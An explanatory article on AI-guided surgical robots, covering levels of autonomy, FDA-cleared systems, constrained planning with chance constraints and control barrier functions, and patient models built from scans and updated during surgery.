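# AI-guided surgical robots: testing plans in simulation, stating uncertainty and handing over to human surgeons

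## What surgical robots do today and where AI planning would fit

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that positions or moves surgical instruments in a patient's body. The field dates from 1985, when engineers built a robot to help take samples of brain tissue. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that robots' share of general surgery rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. The best-known machine is the da Vinci, which Intuitive Surgical introduced in 2000 for keyhole surgery, where the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long, thin instruments.

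With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, watches the camera feed and moves a pair of hand controls, and the instruments copy the movements. This is called teleoperation. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, also describe shared control, which falls between teleoperation and supervised autonomy. With the Mako robot for joint replacement, for example, the surgeon pushes the cutting tool by hand, and the arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the region allowed by the plan. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a person watches, approves steps and can stop it. A fully autonomous robot would plan and perform a whole operation without a surgeon, but no such robot exists.

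AI planning would take over decisions about where to cut, in what order, and what to avoid, which are separate from the hand movements. Surgeons make nearly all of these decisions themselves today.

### The levels of autonomy

Researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5. The version below comes from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapts an earlier scale for medical robots in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medical device in the country.

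| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing: there is no robot | Everything | Surgery by hand |
| 1, robot assistance | Follows, steadies or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement directly | da Vinci (keyhole surgery) |
| 2, task autonomy | Runs a preprogrammed action for one task | Chooses the action and supplies its settings | CorPath GRX (steering catheters through arteries) |
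| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient, then carries one out | Picks or revises the plan, approves it and watches | TSolution One (milling bone) |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Picks the best plan, carries it out and adjusts it | Approves the plan and supervises | None |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and operates without approval or help | May step in, but need not | None |

The definition of Level 4 matters most for AI planning because it is where the scale introduces uncertainty. A Level 4 robot may ask the surgeon to take over when its uncertainty exceeds the limit for safe operation, but it must also be able to finish the procedure if the surgeon never intervenes. These provisions are hard to reconcile, since a robot that is too uncertain to continue safely should not finish the procedure alone.

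### How many robots sit at each level

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases for every surgical robot cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older models that gained new clearances in that period. They identified 49 robots from 37,981 records. Forty-two (86%) were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5.

Of the three robots at Level 3, one mills bone for joint implants, one takes samples from the prostate, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Two first gained clearance in 2011 and the other in 2015. Only four of the 34 robots that were new in the review period were above Level 1. Lee and colleagues see a trend toward greater autonomy in these figures, but it is weak. Companies added a few robots that automate a task, but none after 2015 that plans for the individual patient.

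Little of this autonomy involved machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA filings, and these helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. The makers of three more advertised such features on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention them. The bone-milling robot, one of the most autonomous on the list, had no machine-learning features and instead computes a path from a scan and follows it.

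Reviewers disagree about some of the grades. Lee and colleagues put the AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, at Level 2. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, use the same scale and put it at Level 3. The FDA review puts bone milling at Level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put it at Level 4. Much of the disagreement comes from using different criteria. Gumbs and colleagues consider whether the machine or the hand cuts the tissue, whereas Lee and colleagues also consider who chose the plan. The question of who chose the plan is more useful for AI planning, because a machine can cut independently while following a plan made entirely by a human.

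Several robots have reached the US market since the review ended. The FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*), and in July 2026 it authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*). All three are soft-tissue robots that surgeons teleoperate. Autonomy has increased in small steps. The Maestro robot uses machine learning to recognise the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep them in view. Agler (2026) gives it as an example in a set of FDA slides, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, and places "autonomous tasks in robotic surgery" on a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy. This is a change of tone for the FDA, which had long preferred the term "robotically-assisted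 surgical devices" on the grounds that the surgeon controls every movement. The agency has also drafted guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit for review (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

Nobody seems to have repeated the count by level. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on the figures for 2015 to 2023. There is little sign of much change since then. Intuitive says its newest da Vinci has more than 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier model, but the surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

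### Robots that already carry out an approved plan

Some machines do operate on patients by themselves once a clinician has approved a plan, and they have done so for years.

Bone milling is the clearest case. A joint replacement requires a cavity in the bone that fits the implant closely. With ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot, the surgeon first fixes small titanium pins in the patient's leg, then takes a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image that shows the pins. Software plans the cutter's path from the scan, and the surgeon checks it. In the operating room, the robot uses the pins to locate the bone and mills the cavity while the surgeon supervises. Yip and Das report that in clinical trials the robot left a smoother surface than surgeons working by hand and kept closer to the plan. Some dental robots drill the jaw for implants in much the same way.

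In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a thin flap in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and another reshapes the tissue underneath. Both lasers follow a programmed sequence.

Radiosurgery destroys a tumour with focused beams of radiation. Lee and colleagues left it out of their count because it needs no incision. With the CyberKnife system, the surgeon marks the tumour on a scan, software computes a set of beams that concentrates the dose there, and the surgeon adjusts the plan before treatment. The tumour may move as the patient breathes, so the system takes X-ray images at intervals and, between images, tracks optical markers on a snug vest the patient wears. It estimates the tumour's position at each moment from the relation between the images and the markers, and updates the target.

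### Why soft tissue is harder

All these machines depend on registration, which means aligning a scan or model made before surgery with what the robot finds during it. The planned cuts are in the scan's coordinates, so if the alignment is off by five millimetres, the robot will cut five millimetres from the right place, even if the plan is perfect.

Registration is manageable for bone because bone keeps its shape. Once the robot has located a few points on a thigh bone, it knows where the rest of the bone is, and milling one part does not move the rest. A pin can loosen or a leg can shift, so Yip and Das overstate the case when they write that plans for bone transfer to the patient "without fail", but these errors are simple and a robot can correct them by locating the points again. The brain is an intermediate case. The skull gives a rigid frame, and one robot that Yip and Das describe could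 locate targets inside it with an error of under two millimetres, but brain tissue is soft, so surgeons need fresh images as it moves. In laser eye surgery the machine holds the eye still, while in radiosurgery the target moves but nobody is cutting or pulling at it.

Soft organs lack these advantages. They slide and stretch when an instrument touches them, their bleeding hides the view, and each cut changes the shape of what remains. Carrying out the plan therefore makes it out of date. Anatomy also differs between patients, and scars from earlier operations can rearrange it. Agler lists two risks of autonomous devices among others: they may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, and they may complete a mistake before anyone can interrupt them.

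The AquaBeam shows that a robot can follow a plan to remove soft tissue from patients if the task is narrow enough. The surgeon marks the outline of the prostate and the depth of the cut on live ultrasound images, and the robot's water jet removes tissue inside those limits while the surgeon watches. The robot does not have to separate one structure from another, clip a vessel or sew. Khanna and colleagues note that the autonomous robots in use mostly work on hard tissue and perform simpler manipulations than keyhole surgery requires.

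### The example of a kidney tumour

Removing a small cancer from a kidney involves most of the manipulations that the AquaBeam avoids. The surgeon usually tries to take out the tumour and save the rest of the kidney. Working through small cuts, the surgeon frees the kidney from the fat around it, finds the artery that feeds it and often clamps that artery to reduce bleeding. The surgeon then cuts around the tumour, sews up the hole and releases the clamp. Clamping also deprives the kidney of oxygen, which limits the time the surgeon has for cutting and sewing.

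The surgeon aims to remove the tumour inside a thin layer of healthy tissue, called the margin. A pathologist then examines the margin's outer surface under a microscope. If no tumour reaches that surface, the margin is negative, which is the desired result. Cutting too close to the tumour risks leaving cancer behind, while cutting too wide removes working kidney and may open a large blood vessel.

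A planning system would start from a CT scan that may be weeks old. The patient lay flat and held a breath for the scan, but typically lies on one side for the operation, with the abdomen full of gas, so the kidney has moved. It moves again when the surgeon frees it, softens when the clamp goes on, and opens along the cut.

Researchers test surgical robots in stages. They start with phantoms, which are artificial organs often made of silicone or gel. Ex vivo tests then use real tissue outside the body, such as a pig's organ from a butcher, and in vivo tests use a living animal or person. Ex vivo results should be read with the difference in mind, because the tissue does not bleed or breathe. STAR, a robot that sews by itself, has joined lengths of bowel in phantoms and in live pigs. SRT-H, a system that learned from recordings of surgery, has removed gallbladders ex vivo. The Chinese University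 of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that an AI system carried out single tasks within an operation on a live animal, where it held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. None of these results comes from a human patient.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The system cannot predict with certainty how any plan for the kidney will turn out, for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation. Two kidneys with identical measurements may still bleed by different amounts from the same cut, and more data will not remove the difference. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, for example when the patient has a second artery to the kidney and the system's data include few such cases, or when the scan is too blurred to show where the tumour ends.

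Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different responses. A new ultrasound image, or a surgeon who has seen the anatomy before, can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The team can only prepare for aleatoric uncertainty, by allowing a wider margin or having blood ready for transfusion. If a system reports a single "confidence" figure, the team can't tell from it which response is needed.

### Four checks for a planning system

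In the order in which a kidney operation would use them, four checks could make AI planning safer:

1. The system plans within stated constraints, for example a minimum margin and a minimum distance from the main artery.
2. It tests the plan's critical assumptions, those whose failure would make the plan unsafe, on a computer model of this patient. One such assumption is that the clamp stops all the blood flowing to the tumour.
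3. It reports the predicted outcomes as probabilities, such as the chance of a negative margin or of heavy bleeding.
4. It hands over to the surgeon when it is unsure and the possible harm is large.

A good surgeon at a da Vinci console already does all of this, mostly without writing it down, but an AI planner would have to do it explicitly. Others have asked for parts of the list. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of how surgeons and robots share control, argues that every automated function should declare its uncertainty and its handover plan.

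No cleared robot appears to combine the four checks for soft tissue. A May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology*, as Nordqvist summarises it, found that autonomous soft-tissue surgery was still at an early stage, with the more advanced demonstrations limited to ex vivo tissue and animals. Among the machines in hospitals, the AquaBeam probably comes closest, since it keeps within limits that a surgeon draws for each patient. But neither Lee and colleagues nor Khanna and colleagues describe it as forecasting the result or deciding for itself when to stop and ask.

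## Planning an operation within safety constraints

A planning system turns a surgical goal, such as removing a kidney tumour while sparing the rest of the organ, into movements of the robot's arms. It chooses the steps and their order (task planning), so that the clamp goes on the artery before the cut and comes off after the sewing. For each step it plans a path (motion planning), such as the curve that the blade follows beneath the tumour. Then it sends commands to the motors many times a second and checks that each movement had the expected effect.

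Safety constraints can restrict the order of the steps ("clamp before cutting"), the path (a minimum distance from the artery) or the motors (a maximum force).

### Hard limits and trade-offs

Some constraints rule out any plan that breaks them, however good the rest of it is. Surgeons already follow such rules. *T-FIX* (2025), a test of whether an AI's explanations rely on features that experts recognise, lists several for gallbladder removal. One forbids cutting through any duct or vessel until the surgeon has identified it beyond doubt. Another requires a switch to open surgery or a partial removal when scarring hides the anatomy. Robots can also have hard limits on force. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) describes a robot for reaching the ducts of the pancreas and liver. When the robot works autonomously, its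 arm stops if contact puts more than 5 newton-metres of torque on a joint.

Other aims can be traded off against one another. A surgeon may accept two more minutes of clamping to save some healthy kidney tissue, or lose some of that tissue to finish sooner. A planner usually gives each aim a weight, adds up the weighted scores and looks for the plan with the best total.

Putting the hard limits into the same total as large penalties lets the software trade safety for speed. Researchers often do this in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Suppose that hitting the artery loses 100 points and each minute saved earns one. A plan that saves two minutes but adds a 1% chance of hitting the artery comes out one point ahead, so the software will prefer it. A bigger penalty only reduces the risk that the software will accept for each minute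 saved. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) likewise objects that penalties fit easily into standard training methods but leave safety as a soft aim, while surgery may tolerate very few violations.

### Plans written as rules

The simplest explicit plan is a finite-state machine, a list of stages with a condition for moving from each to the next. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) used one to cut tumours out of phantom kidneys, and the robot waited for a supervisor's approval before each cut. A state machine is easy to check, but its designers have to foresee every useful order of steps.

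In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) had software work out the order of the robot's actions. They used answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and logical rules and a solver searches for a combination of statements that satisfies all of them. They tested it on peg-and-ring, a training exercise for surgeons. The robot had to put coloured rings on pegs of the same colour with two arms of the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the commercial robot. In their harder version of the exercise, some rings started on the wrong peg, some pegs were already occupied, and some rings had to pass between the arms because neither could reach everything.

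The program describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. To grasp the red ring, an arm must be at the red ring, and afterwards the ring is in its hand. Three prohibitions sit on top of these descriptions:

- An arm with a closed gripper cannot grasp a ring.
- A ring on a peg cannot move elsewhere until an arm has pulled it off.
- No ring can go on an occupied peg.

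Ginesi and colleagues compare these prohibitions to safety requirements in real surgery. The solver starts with facts from the camera, such as which rings each arm can reach. It then searches for a sequence of permitted actions that ends with every reachable ring on its peg. Each time the search fails, the solver adds one time step and tries again, so the first plan it finds is the shortest. If no permitted action is available and the goal is still unmet, it reports that the problem has no solution.

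In one test, other rings occupied the coloured pegs. The solver began by moving a ring to a spare grey peg, although nobody had programmed that manoeuvre. A separate module monitored the movements for failures, such as a fallen ring. When it detected one, the robot stopped, the module sent updated facts to the solver, and the solver made a new plan. The robot recovered in this way from a failed grasp and a failed transfer between the arms.

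Planning took between 0.11 and 0.13 seconds in the three test scenes. In the worst case, where all four rings had to be passed between arms, it took 1.78 seconds, or 8.64 seconds when the solver also had to favour the nearest rings. That is a steep rise for a board with four rings, and an abdomen contains far more objects and possible actions.

In a kidney operation, the equivalent rule would make "cut around the tumour" available only when "artery clamped" and "tumour edge located" are both true. A surgeon could read the rules and the resulting plan before anything moved, and could notice that nobody had included a second artery. But the solver does not check whether the facts it is given are correct. Ginesi and colleagues found that poor light and the small scale of the board sometimes caused vision errors, even though they had calibrated the camera to within a millimetre. If a vision error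 causes an artery to be wrongly recorded as clamped, the solver will produce a plan that follows every rule and is still dangerous. True-or-false statements work for a ring on a peg, but they describe tissue badly, because a surgeon may have freed most of a kidney and left one awkward patch attached.

### Plans learned from surgeons

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images and the robot's state into movements, usually after training on recordings of surgeons. *SRT-H* (2025), published in *Science Robotics* by Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical, describes the best-known surgical example. The system performs one part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that feeds it.

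SRT-H consists of two networks. A high-level planner takes in camera images and writes a short instruction in English, such as "grab gallbladder". A low-level policy turns the instruction and the images into movements of a da Vinci robot. The planner also produces a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that indicates whether a correction is needed. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the correction instead of the task instruction. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the planner runs every three seconds on the five latest camera frames, and the low-level policy generates about two seconds of movement at a time. A surgeon can overrule the planner by speaking an instruction.

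The training data came from people operating the robot on gallbladders from dead pigs. The team recorded about 17 hours on 34 specimens and divided the recordings into short demonstrations, about 16,000 according to the article and 18,000 according to the team. In some, the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for example with the gripper beside the tissue it should have been holding, and then corrected it. A network trained only on competent surgery would have no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

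The team then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen, and it completed all 17 steps on every one. Eight trials are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. Those corrections matter because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time and the robot could never recover, only about 84% of procedures would succeed. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time, but it chose the right correction, out of 18 types, only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because, after a poor correction to a gripper's position, it had time to make a better one three seconds later.

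The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) adds that the system coped when researchers changed the robot's starting position and when they stained the tissue with a dye that looked like blood. The university's description of a "lifelike patient" overstates the test, because the robot worked on ex vivo tissue. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that moving to live surgery brings several challenges. The cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky to fit through keyhole cuts. The robot also paused while a person reloaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors. In a small comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over shorter distances but took about 41% longer. Both used instruments altered so that they did not clip or cut, which allowed them to work on the same specimens.

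SRT-H avoids cutting an unclipped duct because the people in its training recordings avoided doing so. It has no separate list of things it must never do.

### Which mistakes a robot can undo

Ginesi and colleagues argue against learned planning because it needs more data than surgery usually provides and produces plans that experts cannot explain or monitor. The SRT-H team has since weakened the objection about data by collecting what it needed, and replies that logic-based systems struggle with long procedures and with the variety of human tissue. Axel Krieger, who worked on both SRT-H and the earlier bowel-sewing robot STAR, says that STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. Neither team has shown that the other's method fails at its own task, since Ginesi's team worked with plastic rings and the SRT-H team with pig organs.

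The danger of a mistake depends largely on whether it can be undone. In one SRT-H trial, the clip applier closed in on both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to a single tube. The correction took only a few seconds because the error was visible and no clip had gone on. Cutting the wrong tube would be just as visible, but no instruction could undo it. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical policies in video generated by a model, lists grabbing and cutting the wrong tube among the failures observed.

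Cutting into a kidney tumour is worse still, because the mistake may be neither visible nor reversible. The surgeon may learn of it only from the pathologist's report hours or days later, and by then cancer cells may have spread. Kilmer and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding SRT-H's approach of detecting and correcting errors. They are right about the cut itself, because a robot cannot recover from an error that its cameras do not show. Any protection has to come before the cut.

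An explicit plan can still be unsafe. A supervisor who approves a cutting path on a screen is comparing it with the computer's picture of the tumour. They can see if the path runs through the tumour in that picture, but not if the picture shows the tumour in the wrong place.

Written reasons from an AI model help less than they seem to. In *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, ranks the possible next steps of an operation and explains each one. For one gallbladder, it ranked clipping first and gave as its reason that the duct and artery were clearly exposed. A surgeon can usefully check that reason against the view, but the model could give the same reason when the duct was badly exposed and still recommend clipping. A logic planner would offer clipping only if its facts included that the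 duct and artery were exposed.

The two approaches also combine well. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a policy on recordings of surgeons' hand-held instruments and used it to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The policy moved both arms and could request electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Fixed rules allowed the current to flow only if the request exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and a human operator had released a lock. The policy completed three of four operations, and the jaws were closed at every recorded moment when the current was on. In the fourth operation, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand.

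The surgeon also specified the stage of the operation for the policy. Yee and colleagues had built a network to recognise the stage from video, but with the camera used in the live operations, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. The learned task planning therefore failed to carry over to new animals, although the learned movements did.

Yee and colleagues also found that a learned policy can copy a surgeon more closely on average and still be more dangerous to run. Developers usually choose among policies by measuring how closely each one's movements match the surgeon's on recordings held back from training. When the researchers retrained progressively more of the policy's image-processing network, this match improved slightly at each stage. But when they ran the policies in a physics simulator, the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against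 its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

The evidence so far favours using learned policies for movements a robot can repeat, such as reaching, grasping and holding tissue aside. It also favours putting explicit conditions on any action that cuts, clips or burns.

### How wide a margin to plan

A condition on a cut cannot simply say that the blade must never come within a millimetre of the tumour. The system doesn't know exactly where the tumour ends or exactly where the blade will go, so no plan short of removing the kidney could promise that. A chance constraint asks for something achievable:

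P(clearance ≥ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the clearance is the actual distance between the cut and the tumour, d is the smallest acceptable distance, and δ (delta) is the accepted probability that the clearance is less than d. The constraint is still hard, because the planner must reject any plan for which this probability exceeds δ, even if the plan would save a lot of the kidney.

As an illustration, suppose the surgeon requires at least 1 mm of clearance, the operation takes ten cuts, and the accepted risk that any of them comes too close is 1%. The probability that at least one cut fails can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so a limit of 0.1% per cut is enough. This is true even if the errors of different cuts are related. Suppose also that the errors are unbiased, meaning that they average zero, and follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.5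 mm. A Gaussian error falls more than 3.09 standard deviations short only 0.1% of the time. The planner must therefore aim for

1 mm + 3.09 × 1.5 mm ≈ 5.6 mm.

More than four-fifths of that margin allows for error. For comparison, Kilmer and colleagues planned a 6 mm margin, taken from surgical guidelines, and needed about ten cuts per tumour.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions about error. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the upper limit on the total risk if the planner keeps using 5.6 mm.

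| Errors in the ten cuts | Margin needed for 1% total risk | Total risk at 5.6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, unbiased, standard deviation 1.5 mm | 5.6 mm | 1% |
| Same, but with a standard deviation of 0.75 mm | 3.3 mm | Far below 0.001% |
| Same, but with a standard deviation of 2 mm | 7.2 mm | 10% |
| Same, but cuts fall 1 mm closer to the tumour on average | 6.6 mm | 8% |
| Heavy-tailed, unbiased, standard deviation 1.5 mm | 9.8 mm | 6% |

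Bias is dangerous because it shifts every cut in the same direction. It can come from a registration error or from a blade that always drifts towards softer tissue. Averaging over many patients can hide it. If the robot cuts 1 mm too close in half of the patients and 1 mm too wide in the rest, the average error is zero, but the first group faces a higher risk on every cut.

Heavy-tailed errors are usually small but occasionally very large. The last row uses a standard example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation as the Gaussian. Surgical errors may well follow this pattern, since most cuts go to plan but occasionally the tissue slips out of the gripper or the software mistakes a cyst for the edge of the tumour. The standard deviation alone would not reveal the difference, and a few dozen test cuts would not either, because the calculation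 concerns an event that should happen once in a thousand cuts. A team would need about 3,000 cuts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Until then, the figure of 5.6 mm depends mostly on which distribution the team assumes.

The table also shows that more precise measurement spares more kidney than accepting more risk. Halving the standard deviation reduces the margin by 2.3 mm, while accepting ten times the risk reduces it by only about 1.1 mm.

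Sometimes no plan will satisfy the constraints. If a large vessel lies 8 mm from the tumour and needs the same protection, the cut would have to stay 5.6 mm away from both, which is impossible. The planner should then report the conflict, as the peg-and-ring solver does, and let the surgeon decide whether to accept more risk, measure again or remove the whole kidney. A planner that treats its limits as penalties would instead choose a cut too close to both and proceed without reporting the conflict.

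### Keeping the instrument inside a safe region

A robot may deviate from a good plan while carrying it out, and a learned policy may have no written plan at all. Control barrier functions address both problems by checking each commanded movement and altering any that would take the robot out of a safe region.

The designer chooses a function h(x) of the instrument's position x that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. To keep the tip out of a sphere around an artery, with centre c and radius r, a suitable function is h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r², the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. Every command u must then satisfy

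dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command and γ (gamma) is a positive constant. The condition allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If it always holds, h can fall no faster than a decaying exponential, which never reaches zero, so an instrument that starts in the safe region stays there.

In the simplest case, h is the distance from the tip to the forbidden surface. If γ is 2 per second, the tip may approach at up to 20 mm per second from 10 mm away and up to 2 mm per second from 1 mm away. At the surface, it can slide sideways or retreat but may not move closer. When the policy outputs a movement that breaks the condition, the controller finds the closest movement that satisfies it and sends that to the motors instead. This works without retraining the policy or understanding its inner workings.

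In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) put such a filter around several surgical policies. They tested a learned policy on a real dVRK, with a forbidden sphere or cylinder between the instrument and the object it had to pick up. Without the filter, the instrument entered the forbidden zone in all ten trials because the policy took the shortest path. With the filter, it never did. In simulation, the filter cut collisions sharply, but in some settings as many as 18% of runs still ended in a collision. Their proof that the controller is safe assumes that the error in their learned model of the robot's motion never exceeds a measured amount. The remaining collisions suggest that this assumption, or another one in the proof, did not always hold.

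The filter could also prevent the robot from completing its task. One policy picked up a needle in 99% of simulated runs with no obstacles. With a forbidden cylinder and the filter in place, it collided in only 5% of runs but picked up the needle safely in just 12%. The filter changes each movement as little as possible and does not plan another route to the needle.

Tissue makes motion harder to model accurately. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) uses a version of the method that needs no such model, provided that the robot's motor controller follows speed commands reliably. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses the same version to confine the needle to an egg-shaped region, as a backup to its main safety check.

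Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, combined a barrier function with a chance constraint. Their robot arm holds the camera in keyhole surgery and must keep the surgeon's instruments in view. The safe region is a circle in the camera image, and the barrier function h is the circle's squared radius minus the instrument's squared distance from its centre. With the setting they used, h may lose at most half its value in each of the controller's short time steps.

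Friction and bending make the arm move differently from its model, so Wang and colleagues added Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that learns this error from past movements and estimates how uncertain its correction is. The controller shrinks the safe circle as this uncertainty grows. As in the kidney calculation, the chance constraint requires the predicted distance from the centre, plus a multiple of the standard deviation, not to exceed the radius. The multiple comes from the one-dimensional bell curve, but the image has two dimensions, so the true risk can be higher than the stated risk when the uncertainty is large compared with the circle.

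In simulation, the instrument stayed in view 61.73% of the time with no visibility constraint, 98.97% with the barrier function alone and 99.98% with both the barrier function and the learned correction. Wang and colleagues then tested the full system on the Toumai, a commercial surgical robot, using three small spheres sewn to a surgical drape to represent lymph nodes. The system kept its target in view 99.92% of the time. On the first part of that task, a controller that constantly re-centred the picture kept the target in view 100% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the full system, but it moved the camera about 20 times as much in total and produced a jittery view.

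A barrier function with a perfect model would have scored 100% in the simulation. The missing 1% arose because the guarantee does not fully hold when the arm moves differently from the model's prediction, and the learned correction recovered nearly all of that loss. The safe region in this study protects only the surgeon's view, so a camera could satisfy the constraint perfectly while an instrument in the centre of the picture cut the wrong vessel.

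The guarantee covers only the forbidden zones that someone has drawn. Hu and colleagues placed theirs by hand as fixed spheres and cylinders, and the filter kept only the tip of the instrument out of them. The shaft could still press on an artery, and a gripper outside the forbidden zones could tear a vessel by pulling on the tissue around it. They leave finding the zones from camera images to future work.

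In the kidney operation, a zone drawn around the artery on the CT scan would be out of date as soon as the surgeon freed the kidney. If the artery had moved by 8 mm, the filter would still steer the blade away from the artery's old position, possibly towards its new one, and every condition in the mathematics would still hold. A wider zone would help only if the system had a current estimate of the artery's position and of how far wrong that estimate could be.

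## Building a patient model and updating it during surgery

A planner and a safety filter both need the current positions of the tumour and the artery. These come from a patient model, a computer model of one patient's anatomy and often of how the tissue deforms. Software builds the model from a scan before the operation and corrects it with sensor data during the operation. Every stage adds some error, and the next stage usually uses the result as if it were exact.

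### From a scan to a three-dimensional model

A CT scan shows the kidney in one position, but kidneys move as the patient breathes. For *Individually wide range of renal motion evaluated by four-dimensional computed tomography*, Yamashita, Yamashita and colleagues (2014) scanned 20 patients throughout the breathing cycle. The kidneys moved an average of 11.1 mm along the length of the body (range 2.5 to 20.5 mm). Age, sex, height and weight did not predict the amount, so a surgical team would have to measure it in each patient. These patients were breathing normally without anaesthesia, so the figures may differ in an operating room.

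The gas that surgeons pump into the abdomen seems to matter less. *Early Concepts in CT Image-Guided Robotic Vascular Surgery* reports that in a cadaver, structures at the back of the abdomen, where the kidneys lie, shifted by less than a centimetre on average as the gas pressure rose. Changing the body's position moved them slightly more. A surgeon's pulling and cutting would add to both shifts.

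Software next labels each small block of the scan as kidney, tumour or something else, a step called segmentation. Researchers usually score the result with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the software's outline and a reference outline, divided by the sum of the two volumes. A perfect match scores 100%. *Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks for Automated 3D Segmentation of Kidneys* (Alonso-Monsalve, Whitehead and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network on 489 scans of patients treated for suspected kidney cancer. The network scored 95.8% for the kidney and its growths together, but 80.3% for the tumour alone.

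A score of 80% leaves room for errors that matter to a surgeon. For a round tumour 30 mm across, the outline could be almost 2 mm too small all the way round, or the right size but 4 mm out of place. The reference outlines are uncertain too. *The KiTS21 Challenge* (2023) cites a score of 88% for agreement between human readers on an earlier set of kidney scans.

The software then turns the labelled blocks into a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and fills the inside with tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular bases). Smoothing the surface can shave off a small bulge or fill a groove. *A review of 3D printed medical implant design* lists published accuracies from 0.04 to 1.9 mm for outlining anatomy to make such models. In one case it cites, three institutions using different software produced markedly different models of the same tumour patient.

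### Simulating how the tissue deforms

A mesh describes only the organ's shape. To predict what happens when a gripper pulls on it, most researchers use the finite-element method, which treats each tetrahedron as a small piece of elastic material connected to its neighbours at the corners, or nodes. In the simplest version, the software solves

K u = f,

where u lists how far each node moves, f lists the forces on the nodes, and K is a stiffness matrix that depends on the shape and material of every tetrahedron. The software holds still the nodes where the organ is attached, enters the known forces or movements, and solves for the rest. This linear version works for small deformations. When tissue stretches or rotates a lot, K itself changes with u, and the software has to solve the equations repeatedly.

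The model's description of how tissue behaves usually comes from laboratory tests on tissue from other people or animals. *Generalizing Soft Tissue Deformation and Force Prediction Across Material Stiffness and Geometry* (2026) compared several mathematical descriptions of soft materials in SOFA, a widely used simulator. Two were reliable across the stiffness levels tested, but the existing descriptions had trouble with very soft materials. *From Pre- to Intra-operative MRI* (2026) criticises brain simulations for relying on properties measured in specimens and on simplified assumptions about how the brain is held in place.

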